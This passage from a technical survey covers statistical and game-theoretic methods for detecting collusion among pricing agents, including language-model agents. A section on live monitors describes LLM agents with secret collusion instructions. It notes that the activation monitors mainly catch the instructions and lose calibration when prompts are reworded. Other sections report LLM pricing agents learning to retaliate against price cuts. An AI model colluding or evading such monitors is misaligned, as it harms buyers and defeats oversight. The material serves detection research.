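To catch collusion as it begins, a monitor can use a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) alarm, which keeps a running total of the evidence for collusion and resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, trace the classical theory of such alarms to work by Page in 1954.

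If an observation x has probability f₀(x) under competition and f₁(x) under collusion, the evidence from round t is

zₜ = ln[f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ)].

The score starts at S₀ = 0 and follows the update

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ).

The alarm goes off when the score reaches a threshold h. The formula uses natural logarithms, so evidence is measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The observation can be a bid, whether two bids match, or a measure such as the entropy of successive windows or the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them.

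Suppose two agents each bid $3 half the time and $6 half the time because their costs vary. If they compete, their bids match in 50% of rounds. If the expected rate for colluders is 66%, each match adds ln(0.66/0.50), or 0.278 nats, to the score, and each mismatch subtracts 0.386. If two matches are followed by two mismatches and another match, the scores after each round are 0.278, 0.555, 0.170, 0 and 0.278. The fourth score would have been −0.216, but negative scores are reset to zero.

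Under collusion, the score rises by an average of about 0.05 nats a round. With a threshold of ln(1000), or about 6.9, the alarm takes an average of about 6.9/0.05 = 138 rounds, though individual delays would typically differ from this by around 70 rounds. Under competition, the evidence averages −0.054 nats a round, so the score keeps returning to zero.

If the monitor has the right f₀ and rounds are independent, the average time to a false alarm is at least eʰ rounds. In this example, that lower bound is 1,000 and the actual average is roughly 25,000, so a monitor watching 1,000 honest pairs would get a false alarm about every 25 rounds. Doubling the threshold to ln(1,000,000) would make false alarms about a thousand times rarer but also double the detection delay, to 276 rounds.

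The alarm also depends on the 66% figure. If colluders' bids match only 58% of the time, the average evidence is just below zero, so the score reaches the threshold only through chance runs of matches, after about 500 rounds on average. If honest agents' bids match 60% of the time because they share software, the average evidence is slightly positive, and a false alarm comes after about 300 rounds on average. Watching for longer makes this false alarm more likely, a consequence of the detection floor that *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* describes.

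### Looking again and again

Repeating an ordinary test causes a similar build-up of false alarms. If a monitor tests fresh data every week with a false-positive rate of 5%, an honest pair has a 93% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. Testing all the data so far each time slows the build-up, but the chance of a false alarm is still about 19% after ten evenly spaced tests. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary tests with a fixed cutoff will eventually raise a flag by chance if the monitor keeps testing.

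Other tests remain valid whenever the monitor chooses to stop. One of them multiplies the likelihood ratios from every round:

Eₜ = [f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] × … × [f₁(xₜ)/f₀(xₜ)].

Under competition, the expected value of E is 1 in every round, like the balance of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. By Ville's inequality, the chance of E ever reaching 1/α is at most α. With a threshold of 1,000, a competing pair therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever setting off the alarm, however often the monitor checks E.

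The logarithm of E is the CUSUM score without the return to zero. The threshold is again ln(1000), but the logarithm of E takes longer to reach it when collusion starts late. If the two agents compete for 1,000 rounds before they start to collude, the logarithm of E will have fallen to about −54. It would then need about 1,200 rounds of collusion to reach the threshold, compared with about 138 for CUSUM. However, CUSUM will eventually raise a false alarm against any honest pair.

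A monitor can reduce the delay by averaging over possible starting dates. It calculates 1,000 versions of E, each starting in a different round and equal to 1 until then, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 1,000. The guarantee still holds for the average. Averaging requires at most another ln(1000) nats of evidence, so collusion that starts in any of those rounds would take about 276 rounds to detect.

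The same approach works when the monitor doesn't know which agents are colluding. Rose and colleagues describe a test that averages the likelihood ratio over every possible group of colluders. Ten agents can form 1,013 groups of two or more. If the monitor gives each group equal weight, it needs at most 6.9 more nats of evidence, or 138 more rounds at 0.05 nats a round. Rose and colleagues apply their tests to the internal activity of language models, but the calculation would be the same for bids.

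### Competitive and collusive states

A break test is designed to detect one lasting change, but colluders may start a price war and later return to high prices. A hidden Markov model can track these shifts. In this model, the market is in either a competitive or a collusive state, which the monitor can't see, and each state produces different bids. Between rounds, the market moves from competition to collusion with probability a and back with probability b.

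If p is the probability of collusion after the last round, the monitor first allows for a change of state:

p′ = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a.

It then takes the new bid into account:

new p = p′f₁ / [p′f₁ + (1 − p′)f₀].

For example, let a be 1% and b be 2%. Every winning bid is either $6 or $3, and the probability of a $6 bid is 90% under collusion and 20% under competition. If the monitor starts with p at 10%, three winning bids of $6 in a row raise it to 35%, 71% and 91%. One winning bid of $3 then lowers it to 51%.

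This model treats a price war as a return to competition. A monitor can add a third state for price wars, with low bids but a high chance of moving back to collusion. Bids in the price-war and competitive states may look the same at first, so the monitor may have to wait to see whether bids recover before it can tell which state the market was in.

The model also needs probabilities for the bids in each state. A monitor can estimate them from the price trace, but the estimates will only separate one pattern of bids from another. The competitors in the earlier example switch between $3 and $6 as their costs change. The monitor may identify both states correctly and still be wrong to label the $6 state collusive. To avoid this error, the monitor has to calculate the probability of each bid given the cost.

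### Changes in costs, rules or software

The monitor has to set f₀ from a period when it believes the agents were competing, and f₀ can go out of date. In the example of matching bids, if a change in costs or demand raised honest agents' matches from 50% to 55%, the average time to a false alarm would fall from roughly 25,000 rounds to about 1,500.

Updating f₀ continuously would prevent many of these alarms, but it could hide a slow rise in prices. Suppose the winning bid goes up by 1 cent a week and the monitor compares each week with the average of the previous four. The bid will never be more than 2.5 cents above that average, even though it rises from $3 to $6 in under six years. A monitor can keep an early benchmark alongside the updated one and adjust the early one only for measured changes in cost and demand.

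Regulation can also cause a break. *Strategic Pricing and Consumer Welfare under One-Sided Price Regulation* models a German fuel-pricing rule that treats price increases and cuts differently. Such a rule can change the timing and size of every station's price changes at once, and an analyst using a break test could mistake this for the arrival of new software or a change in competition.

Software updates are harder to interpret because they can change how much agents overcharge. In Lee's experiments, four Claude agents earned much higher profits than four DeepSeek agents. If four sellers switched from DeepSeek to Claude overnight, the monitor might see profits jump suddenly. The update would explain when profits jumped but wouldn't show that the new prices were competitive.

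A monitor should record when sellers change models or instructions, and compare those sellers with similar ones that did not. Assad and colleagues compared markets with and without adopters in this way. This comparison isn't possible if a supplier updates every seller's software on the same day.

### Live monitors of language-model agents

Recent work on live monitoring mostly concerns agents that discuss a decision with each other, not agents that set prices. According to Mohsin and Rahman, Tailor (2025) combined several tests of agents' text over repeated runs into a sequential test. Mohsin and Rahman built a monitor that reads a language model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it writes. In their experiments, groups of three to eight agents discussed a choice for four rounds and then voted. Some agents had secret instructions to push for a particular option.

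The alarm caught 93% of collusion attempts with a 1% false-alarm rate, and it went off in the round when the instructions arrived. But it mainly detected the instructions, not a decision to follow them. Mohsin and Rahman trained another detector on agents that all had the same prompt and could choose whether to collude, and it caught only 45% of attempts at the same false-alarm rate. That result is more relevant to tacit collusion, where agents have no instruction to collude.

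A simple rule that only checked for votes for the colluders' option separated collusive from honest discussions almost perfectly after the vote but detected nothing before it. A price monitor could look equally good if researchers tested it only on complete records, where prices have already been high for months. A fairer test would also report how many rounds buyers paid high prices before the monitor raised an alarm.

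Mohsin and Rahman set their alarm threshold using honest discussions, with a method that guarantees the false-alarm rate as long as new honest discussions resemble the earlier ones. The guarantee failed when they reworded the prompts. In a market, a firm could cause the same problem by editing its agent's instructions, so the monitor would need to recalibrate on honest behaviour under the new wording.

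## Checking an agent's record for regret

Every alarm in the previous section compares new bids with a description of honest bidding. A monitor can instead check whether an agent repeatedly passed up profit that it could easily have earned. When two agents both bid $6 in the task market, each gives up the extra 50 cents a round that it would earn by bidding $4. A competing agent has no reason to keep doing this. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, turned this reasoning into an audit of one agent's own record, which requires neither the agent's code nor its rivals' prices.

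Under the regret standard, an agent is not colluding if its prices are close to the best response to the market it faced, including its rivals' prices. A firm can meet this standard whatever other firms do. It also allows prices to move together for innocent reasons, as when hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays.

### Calibrated regret in the task market

Calibrated regret is the average amount per round that an agent could have gained by consistently replacing each of its bids with another:

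R = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the agent's bid in round t, uₜ(p) is what a bid of p would have earned in that round, and σ is a replacement rule such as "bid $4 whenever you bid $6". The rule can treat $3 and $6 bids differently, but it must replace every $6 bid with the same amount. The monitor can therefore find the best replacement for each bid amount separately and add up the gains.

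Suppose two agents, each with a cost of $1, both bid $6 in 50 rounds and $3 in another 50. The table shows what one of them could have earned per round.

| Actual bid | Rounds | Profit if it bids $3 | Profit if it bids $4 | Profit if it bids $6 | Best gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 50 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| $3 | 50 | $1.00 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The agent could have gained 50 cents in half the rounds, so its calibrated regret is 25 cents.

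A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the agent's profit only with what a single fixed bid would have earned. This agent averaged $1.75, whereas bidding $3 or $4 throughout would have averaged $1.50 and bidding $6 throughout $1.25. Its best-in-hindsight regret is therefore minus 25 cents, and a monitor using that measure would clear it. Hartline and colleagues give a similar example in which a seller can recognise buyers who are unwilling to pay much. The seller charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while its rival always charges 0.66. No single price for all buyers would have earned the seller more, but charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66 would have.

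Both measures hold the rival's bids fixed. For a grim-trigger agent, this deliberately excludes the loss from a price war that a bid of $4 might have started. A price that makes sense only because of how rivals would react later is close to what economists mean by collusion. For the same reason, Hartline and colleagues object to algorithms that learn by taking rivals' reactions into account.

The monitor must also count declining as an action. If two agents take turns bidding $6 and declining, the one that declines could have earned $3 by bidding $4. Each agent declines half the time, so its regret is $1.50 a round. A record of only the bids would show no regret.

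### The audit step by step

A firm usually knows what it sold at the price it charged, but not what it would have sold at other prices. The audit gets around this by using the randomness in the agent's pricing. For every round, the firm must record the probability its software assigned to each price, the price it drew, and the quantity it sold. Hartline and colleagues suggest that firms could use cryptography to prove that they drew each price from the stated probabilities.

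1. It estimates sales at each price by dividing the quantity sold by the probability of the price charged, and entering zero for the other prices. Suppose an agent bids $4 in 5% of rounds and always wins with it. Each win counts as 1/0.05 = 20 tasks, but the entry is zero in the other 95% of rounds. The average is one task per round, which is what the agent would have won by always bidding $4.
2. It calculates the gain from replacing each price with every other price, keeps the best replacement for each, and adds up the gains.
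3. It repeats the calculation for every cost the firm might plausibly have and keeps the lowest total.
4. It adds a margin of error, which is larger when the agent rarely tries some prices. The agent passes if the result is no more than twice a target level r.

The audit is reliable if the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) · (k · p̄/r)² · (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of prices, p̄ is the highest price, π is the smallest probability that the agent gives to any price, and α is the permitted chance of error. An agent with regret of at most r then passes with probability at least 1 − α. An agent whose regret is at least 2r at every plausible cost fails with the same probability.

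Suppose the monitor knows that the cost is $1, and each agent makes one usual bid but tries each of the other two bids in 5% of rounds. If both usually bid $6, each has a regret of about 51 cents. If both usually bid $3, each has a regret of about 9 cents, which comes from the random bids. A target of 25 cents separates the two pairs. At 95% confidence, the formula requires about 27 million rounds, or 51 years at one round a minute.

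The formula covers the worst case, and much less data would often be enough. In this example, the estimate for the colluding pair would typically be within about 4 cents of the truth after 100,000 rounds, or ten weeks. A monitor that stopped then would be relying on its knowledge of this example, without the general guarantee.

Choosing the best replacement and measuring its gain on the same rounds also overstates regret. In simulations for *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, sorting bids into 320 bins instead of 20 raised one regret estimate from 0.0022 to 0.0036. The increase disappeared when the researchers chose the replacements on one half of the data and measured the gain on the other.

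### Prices the agent never tries

The 2024 audit works only if the agent gives every price some probability in every round. Hartline and colleagues show how to add random prices to existing software, but an honest seller may have reasons to avoid some prices, such as those that don't end in 99 cents. It may also be unwilling to share its price probabilities.

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, by Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), removes this requirement. For a price the agent never tried, the monitor assumes the highest sales consistent with the record. Raising a price cannot increase sales, so the monitor uses the estimate for the nearest lower price the agent did try, or assumes every possible sale if there is no such price. The result is the agent's pessimistic calibrated regret, the highest regret consistent with its record.

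Suppose two competing agents always bid $3, so each wins half the tasks. Based on the record, one of them might have won just as many at $6, earning $2.50 a round instead of $1. Its pessimistic regret is therefore $1.50, and it fails the check. If it instead bids $4 in 5% of rounds and loses every time, the monitor can infer that $6 would have lost too. The agent's regret falls to 5 cents, and with enough data it passes without ever bidding $6.

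The change doesn't help a colluder that always bids $6 against a rival that also bids $6. The monitor correctly assumes that a bid of $4 would have won every task, and calculates a regret of 50 cents. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that no audit can be more lenient about missing data and still reliably fail agents with high regret.

They also show that a monitor does not need the agent's probabilities if they change slowly, because it can estimate them from how often each price appears over a stretch of rounds. The monitor would still need sales data, and they leave open how it could check that the probabilities change slowly.

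A pass applies only to the record, not to the software. A firm that flips a coin to choose between a collusive and a competitive algorithm passes if it ends up using the competitive one. The monitor therefore has to repeat the audit as new data come in.

### When the monitor does not know the cost

The third step resolves uncertainty about the firm's cost in the firm's favor, which can also help colluders. In the task market, undercutting a $6 bid with a $4 bid raises an agent's profit only if the task costs less than $2. If the monitor considers a cost of $2 plausible, two agents that always bid $6 will have no measured regret, even though their true cost is $1.

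Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations. Two Q-learning agents with no memory of past prices had costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and chose from 19 prices between 0.05 and 0.95. After a million rounds, they usually charged 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. The first agent's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10 but 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. The agent would pass a test with a threshold of 0.006 if the monitor accepted the higher cost.

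That comparison leaves out the margin of error. These agents made random choices in only 1% of rounds, spread over 19 prices, so the formula gives a margin of about 150 at 95% confidence, while no seller in the simulation could earn even 1 per round. The full audit would have failed these agents at any assumed cost, and would also have failed any competitive agent that explored so little.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang recommend that regulators investigate which costs are reasonable for the industry. They also suggest requiring third-party pricing software to record the cost each firm enters. Their method assumes that a firm's cost stays the same from round to round, so it fits task markets best when tasks are similar.

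### Looking for any competitive explanation

*Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) considers a monitor with even less information. The monitor sees both agents' prices and a measure of shared changes in demand, but not the agents' sales or utilities (what each agent is trying to maximise). It looks for utilities that would make the observed prices a competitive equilibrium.

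In the experiments, the method assumes each agent's demand is a linear function of both prices and the demand measure, with unknown coefficients. For each pair of prices, it calculates a gap, roughly how much the agents could still gain by changing their prices. It then picks the coefficients that make the gaps as small as possible overall.

Real competitors make mistakes, so the gaps need not be zero. Hespanhol and Aswani assume that competitors' gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many small gaps and a few large ones. The monitor fits an exponential distribution to the gaps and measures D, the largest distance between the fitted and observed cumulative distributions. It rejects the hypothesis of competition if D is above a cutoff, which falls as data accumulate. The table gives some of their results from simulated markets.

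| Observations | Cutoff | D when competing | D when colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.325 | 0.317 | 0.261 |
| 20 | 0.234 | 0.206 | 0.263 |
| 50 | 0.150 | 0.089 | 0.301 |
| 500 | 0.047 | 0.022 | 0.335 |

The test cleared the competitors at all eight sample sizes tested and rejected the colluders at every size except 10. It used far less data than the regret audit needs. But each result comes from a single run, so the experiment doesn't establish the test's false-positive rate or power. The simulated colluders also maximised their joint revenue, which makes them easier to detect than agents that have learned to collude partially.

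The test depends only on the shape of the distribution of gaps, not on their size. With 500 observations, the colluders' average gap was more than 60 times the competitors'. If those large gaps had followed an exponential curve, the colluders would have passed. With an estimate of how large honest mistakes usually are, a monitor could also use the size of the gaps.

Prices also have to vary. If two agents always charge the same prices and demand never changes, the monitor can find coefficients that make those prices an equilibrium. Hespanhol and Aswani stress that rejection does not prove collusion. The monitor may have assumed the wrong form of demand.

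### Agents that fail without colluding

An agent can also have high regret because it learns badly. The stubborn agent that always bids $6 has the same regret as a grim-trigger agent when its rival also bids $6. Hartline and colleagues accept that an agent that fails the regret test may not be colluding, but they argue that regulators can still require agents to pass because firms can easily obtain algorithms that do. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes a standard way to convert any algorithm with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret into one with vanishing calibrated regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang add that a firm seeking profit has no good business reason to use software that fails to optimise.

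This reply justifies requiring firms to use competent software, but it doesn't make a failed audit evidence of collusion. According to *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024), Hartline himself now argues that some high prices are better described as one firm's non-competitive behaviour.

An agent can even fail by charging too little. If it bids $3 against a rival that stays at $6, it earns $2 when it could have earned $3. Its regret is $1, twice that of the colluders, although the buyer is getting the lowest available price. The monitor should therefore check whether the more profitable price is lower or higher than the agent's own, which the second step of the audit already shows.

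### High prices against an agent with no regret

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, show that prices can be high even when one of two sellers has no regret. In their simplest market, the product costs nothing to make, the buyer pays up to $1, and the cheaper seller gets the sale. Competition would push the price close to zero. One seller uses a learning algorithm whose calibrated regret vanishes. Its rival then chooses a fixed probability distribution and draws every price from it, regardless of what happens in the market.

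If the rival always charged $1, the learner would undercut it and take every sale. Suppose instead that the rival randomises, charging more than x with probability 1/(e·x) for any x from 1/e (about 37 cents) to just under $1, and exactly $1 in 37% of rounds. A learner that charges x then earns x · 1/(e·x), or about 37 cents a round, whichever x it chooses. By adjusting these probabilities slightly, the rival can make a price just below $1 the learner's best choice. The learner then gets the sale only when the rival charges $1, the rival gets the other sales, and each earns about 37 cents a round. The buyer pays an average of about 74 cents, and numerical results from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest that prices can reach at least this level.

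The learner would pass a regret audit, since no other price would have earned it more. The rival makes no threats, because its prices don't depend on what the learner does. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to cover strategies without explicit threats.

Hartline, Wang and Zhang reply that the rival would fail the audit. With the learner's price just below $1, the rival could earn almost $1 by slightly undercutting it in every round, so its regret is about 63 cents. The rival holds back only because the learner would eventually follow its prices down. Both teams agree that prices become competitive if both sellers have vanishing calibrated regret. A monitor therefore has to audit every seller, since a firm that audits only its own agent could pass in a market where buyers are paying far too much.

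Auditing every agent for best-in-hindsight regret would still not be enough to rule out collusion. Hartline, Wang and Zhang construct a market where both sellers have vanishing regret by this measure but charge high prices in a constant share of rounds. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two standard algorithms with vanishing best-in-hindsight regret reached the competitive price in simulations, but also shows that this property alone does not guarantee competition.

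### Coupled bidders and noisy competitors

The bidders in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, who each bid like a competitor but move together, are a harder case for the audit. They have some regret, since the paper proves that a perfectly coupled bidder could earn more by following the shared signal only half as far. But honest bidders in the same auction also have regret, because their bids vary randomly in ways that don't increase their profit. A threshold high enough to pass the honest bidders will also pass the coupled bidders if the coupled bidders' regret is no higher.

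In the paper's simulations, coupled bidders had less regret than honest bidders in all 32 combinations of coupling strength and market conditions that the researchers tested. Bidders valued the item at between 0 and 1, and at the highest noise setting, regret was about 0.034 for honest bidders and about 0.016 for strongly coupled bidders. Coupled bidders probably have less regret because when one bids too high, the other tends to do the same, so the mistake costs less. The researchers conjecture that this result holds in general, but they have not proved it.

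The result also depends on the variation in honest bidders' bids being noise. If these bidders were instead responding sensibly to information the monitor lacks, they could have almost no regret, and a stricter threshold might catch the coupled bidders. The Ethereum data show that much of the variation between bids is unexplained, but not whether it is noise.

The pattern does not hold in every market. Suppose two agents in the task market, each with a constant cost of $1, bid $3 half the time and $6 half the time. If they bid independently, each would gain an average of 25 cents whenever it replaced a $6 bid with $4, so its regret is 12.5 cents a round. If their bids always match, as in the 100-round example, each has a regret of 25 cents a round. Coupling doubles their regret here, so an audit would be more likely to catch the coupled pair than the independent one.

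## Testing how agents respond to forced price changes

A regret audit cannot distinguish a stubborn agent from a grim-trigger agent while everyone bids $6. A monitor with access to the agents' policies can tell them apart by forcing the rival to change its bid and recording how the agent responds. Calvano and colleagues used this kind of test to argue that Q-learners punish price cuts. Later studies have reproduced their result, but researchers disagree about whether it shows that threats keep prices high.

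### Running the test

The monitor freezes the policies and lets the agents play until their prices settle or repeat. It then makes two copies of the market. In one, play continues without interference. In the other, the monitor forces one agent to charge a lower price for a single round, then lets it follow its own policy again. Any later difference between the copies is an effect of the cut.

A rival that lowers its price after a forced price cut is not necessarily punishing the agent that cut. If the monitor forces one agent in the task market from $6 down to $4, a rival playing grim trigger bids $3, but so would a rival that maximised only its current profit.

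Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use a firm that maximises only its current profit as a baseline. In the market that Calvano and colleagues built, such a firm responds to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price 29% to 44% as much. If the rival drops from $1.81 to $1.63, the firm would lower its price by 5 to 8 cents even though it isn't punishing the rival. Tran and Yu count a response as punishment if it is larger than this baseline and the rival's cut is unprofitable.

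Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, apply a similar correction over 25 rounds:

E_net = E − E_myopic.

E is how far the rival's price falls below its price in the undisturbed copy, added up over the 25 rounds. E_myopic is the same total for an imaginary firm that chooses the best one-round reply to the deviator's prices. Both are measured in steps on a grid of 33 prices.

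In the condition with the largest response, E was 6.99 and E_net was 3.61, so ordinary best responses accounted for almost half of the apparent punishment. Excluding price cuts too small to register in the rival's Q-table, best responses accounted for 32% to 50% of the response in three of the four conditions where agents could see each other's prices. In the fourth, the rival cut its price by less than a best responder would have.

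A monitor that checks only for punishment can also miss high prices. In half of Arslan and colleagues' conditions, the Q-table that set each agent's price had no information about the rival's price, so agents could not retaliate. Agents that kept the same partner throughout training still settled at about $1.66, compared with $1.58 for agents that changed partners and a competitive price of $1.47. In the fixed pairs, from 80% of the starting points, a price cut raised profit immediately and drew no response. A regret audit would flag most of these prices.

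### Retaliation that deters only simple cuts

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the forced-deviation test on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. The rival lowered its price in 1,013 of them, on average from about $1.78 to the competitive price of $1.47. This cut was much larger than the best response, which would have been about 7 cents by the market's demand formula. The forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs, which confirms Calvano and colleagues' finding on this point.

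They then checked whether the agent could have gained by deviating in some other way. With the rival's policy frozen, the agent faces only 225 situations, so a computer can calculate its best plan exactly. That plan raised the agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already following their best plan, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

In the task market, an agent can lose money by cutting its bid once, even when a longer plan would be profitable. For example, suppose each agent bids $4 after a round in which one bid $6 and the other $4, and bids $6 otherwise. The table shows what an agent could earn at a discount factor of 0.9.

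| What the agent does | Its profit in successive rounds | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps to $6 | $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, $2.50, … | $25.00 |
| Bids $4 once, then follows the rule | $3.00, $1.50, $2.50, $2.50, … | $24.60 |
| Alternates between $4 and $3 | $3.00, $2.00, $3.00, $2.00, … | $25.26 |

In the last row, the agent undercuts the $6 bid with $4, then the rival's $4 response with $3. The rule includes no response to a bid of $3 against $4, so the rival goes back to $6 and the agent can start again. A test of one-round deviations rules out such plans only if it covers every situation, including those that arise after a deviation, but the forced-deviation test starts only from the agents' usual prices. Frick's finding that 36% of deviations were unprofitable has the same limitation, because it also concerns one-period cuts.

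Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also forced agents to raise their price to the monopoly level. The rival cut its price in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, to about $1.51 on average, although a cartel should welcome the increase. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, had already found price wars after price rises. They also observed that algorithms may settle on outcomes worse than the competitive benchmark and punish departures from those outcomes.

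Retaliation against a price rise is odd but compatible with deterrence. In one equilibrium that Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe, two firms sustain a middle price by charging the low price after any departure from it, including a rise. Each firm's strategy is the best response to the other's. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that a punishment rule may respond to departures in either direction.

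They put more weight on why prices recover. Frozen, deterministic policies always end up in a repeating loop of prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, only one loop was possible, so prices had to return to it after any disturbance. Even pairs of random Q-tables returned to their original prices in 70% of trials, taking about 14 rounds, compared with 99% of trials and 5 rounds for trained pairs.

Price recovery is therefore weak evidence of a reward-and-punishment scheme. It isn't evidence against one either, because in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's three-price game, every fully collusive equilibrium also returns to its high price from every situation.

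In another test, 77% of the trained agents undercut a scripted grim-trigger opponent within four rounds and never regained its cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso take this as a sign that the agents had no working model of their opponent. But the agents did badly against all nine scripted opponents, so the result may only show that they cannot handle unfamiliar opponents.

The profitable plans are the best evidence that retaliation did not fully deter price cuts. In a check on five pairs of agents, training until the policies were stable reduced the average gain from these plans to 10.4%. Retaliation made the simplest price cut unprofitable, but high prices also depended on neither agent finding a better plan.

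### Language models that match price cuts

Tran and Yu also ran the forced-deviation test on Q-learners and classified them as punishers. When one agent was forced to cut its price, its rivals responded with cuts 1.3 times as large, and the deviation lost money. This does not contradict the 17.5% gain, because Tran and Yu test whether a one-period deviation is profitable, whereas Lopes de Moraes and De Losso test whether any deviation is.

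In the same study, small language models trained with reinforcement learning as pricing agents behaved differently depending on their training opponent. Copies of Qwen3-0.6B that trained against each other ignored their rival and learned to add a fixed markup to cost, which put prices near the competitive level.

Other copies trained against scripted opponents. One opponent played tit-for-tat, copying the agent's last price, so the agent learned to keep its price high. Another undercut the monopoly price about half the time, and the agent learned to match the cuts. Tran and Yu then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself.

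| Opponent in training | Price | Profit relative to competition | Share of a 10% cut that the rival follows | Deviator's gain from the cut, in rounds of competitive profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Twice cost | 1.50 | 0% | +0.39 |
| One that undercuts | Twice cost | 1.49 | 100% | −0.18 |

A monitor with only price and profit data could not distinguish these pairs. The agents in the first row had learned to avoid punishment but not to punish, so either could have undercut the other at a profit. The agents in the second row enforced the high price, even though training had rewarded them only for coping with a rival that undercuts.

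This enforcement was fragile, and only four of nine training runs produced it. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable when the rival matched them, because both agents were charging more than the monopoly price. Without help, no language model learned to wage the costlier price war that would have stopped the scripted rival from undercutting, and the models almost never tried one during training.

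Of nine untrained pricing agents given only a prompt, only GPT-5.2 retaliated. It matched 10% price cuts in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. It was unclear whether its deviations gained or lost money, so the finding that it retaliated is based on the size of its response.

Many of the others set high prices in reaction to the numbers in the prompt. Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should leave the Collusion Index unchanged in any equilibrium. Under their own prompt, the index changed for six of the seven agents.

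These results also weaken some earlier evidence of punishment. Fish and colleagues had estimated how an agent's price followed its rival's previous price. Tran and Yu found a similar relationship in an agent told to consider only the current period, which therefore had no reason to punish. The agents' written responses were also unreliable evidence of punishment. Some openly available models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated when a rival cut its price.

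### Giving agents new partners

A monitor can also test whether high prices depend on a particular partner. In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022) trained pairs of Q-learners in separate sessions, froze their policies and matched agents from different sessions. In training, the Collusion Index averaged between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on the firms' costs. With new partners, profits fell to about the competitive level and stayed there. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar drop in 2,000 new pairings, with the price version of the index falling from 0.67 to 0.13.

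Given this collapse, the agents must have been responding to prices in ways that suited their original partners. If each had simply charged a high price whatever its rival did, like the stubborn agent, it would have done the same with a new partner. Differences in their usual prices don't explain the collapse, since agents from pairs that had settled on the same price did no better together (0.14).

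The original pairs may have had threats despite the collapse. Suppose one pair in the task market punishes any departure from $6 with a round at $3, and another pair with a round at $4. An agent from the first pair returns to $6 only after both agents have bid $3, and an agent from the second only after both have bid $4. At a discount factor of 0.9, both threats deter undercutting.

When an agent from one pair is matched with an agent from the other, they end up bidding $3 and $4 forever unless both start at $6. Each waits for a joint punishment that never happens, so high prices disappear even though both agents came from pairs with effective threats. Because the result depends on the starting point, a monitor should try many starting points, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did by averaging over all 225.

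Some of the fall may also be a general effect of facing an unfamiliar agent. Arslan and colleagues compared Q-learners trained with a single partner to Q-learners whose partners changed regularly during training. When the Q-learners were paired with agents from a separate experiment, the index fell by 0.28 for the first group and 0.18 for the second. The difference was too uncertain to establish that training with a single partner made agents more dependent on that partner.

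High prices that survive re-matching don't prove collusion either. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents that could see only their own last price, and so could not retaliate against a rival's pricing. In some markets, mainly those with higher costs, these agents still learned to earn high profits, and the index barely changed when they were paired with new partners.

A forced price cut can lose an agent money even if its rival doesn't respond. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (2021) describes "self-punishment", in which an algorithm learns a reward-punishment scheme that doesn't depend on its rival's actions. For example, an agent might keep its own price unprofitably low for several rounds after a cut. A monitor should therefore check whether the agent's loss came from its rival's response or from its own later prices.

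### Mapping every response

A forced price cut tests one departure at a time. If the agents' policies are deterministic and their memory is short, the monitor can instead query their policies in every situation and draw what Eschenbaum and Meylahn call a strategy graph. Each node is a situation, such as the last pair of prices. One arrow, called the successor edge, leads from each node to the situation that comes next when both agents follow their policies. From any node, the arrows eventually lead into a loop, called an attractor, which can be a single node with an arrow to itself.

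If a graph has several separate parts, Eschenbaum and Meylahn analyse the largest. Two of their measures are especially useful.

- **Attractor in-degree** is the number of arrows that lead directly into the attractor, including its own. If the attractor has several nodes, it is the average over them.
- **Maximum betweenness** measures the biggest bottleneck. For each node outside the attractor, the monitor counts how many nodes have a path to the attractor that passes through it, including the node itself. The highest count is the maximum betweenness.

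After a departure, competitors can return directly to the competitive price, whereas colluders may first have to go through a round of punishment. Collusion should therefore produce a lower in-degree and a higher maximum betweenness. The table shows both measures for pairs in the task market, which has 16 situations when agents remember one round.

| Pair | Usual bids | Attractor in-degree | Maximum betweenness |
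|---|---|---|---|
| Always bids $3 | $3 | 16 | 1 |
| Punishes for one round at $3 | $6 | 2 | 15 |
| Grim trigger | $6 until a deviation | 15 | 1 |
| Always bids $6 | $6 | 16 | 1 |

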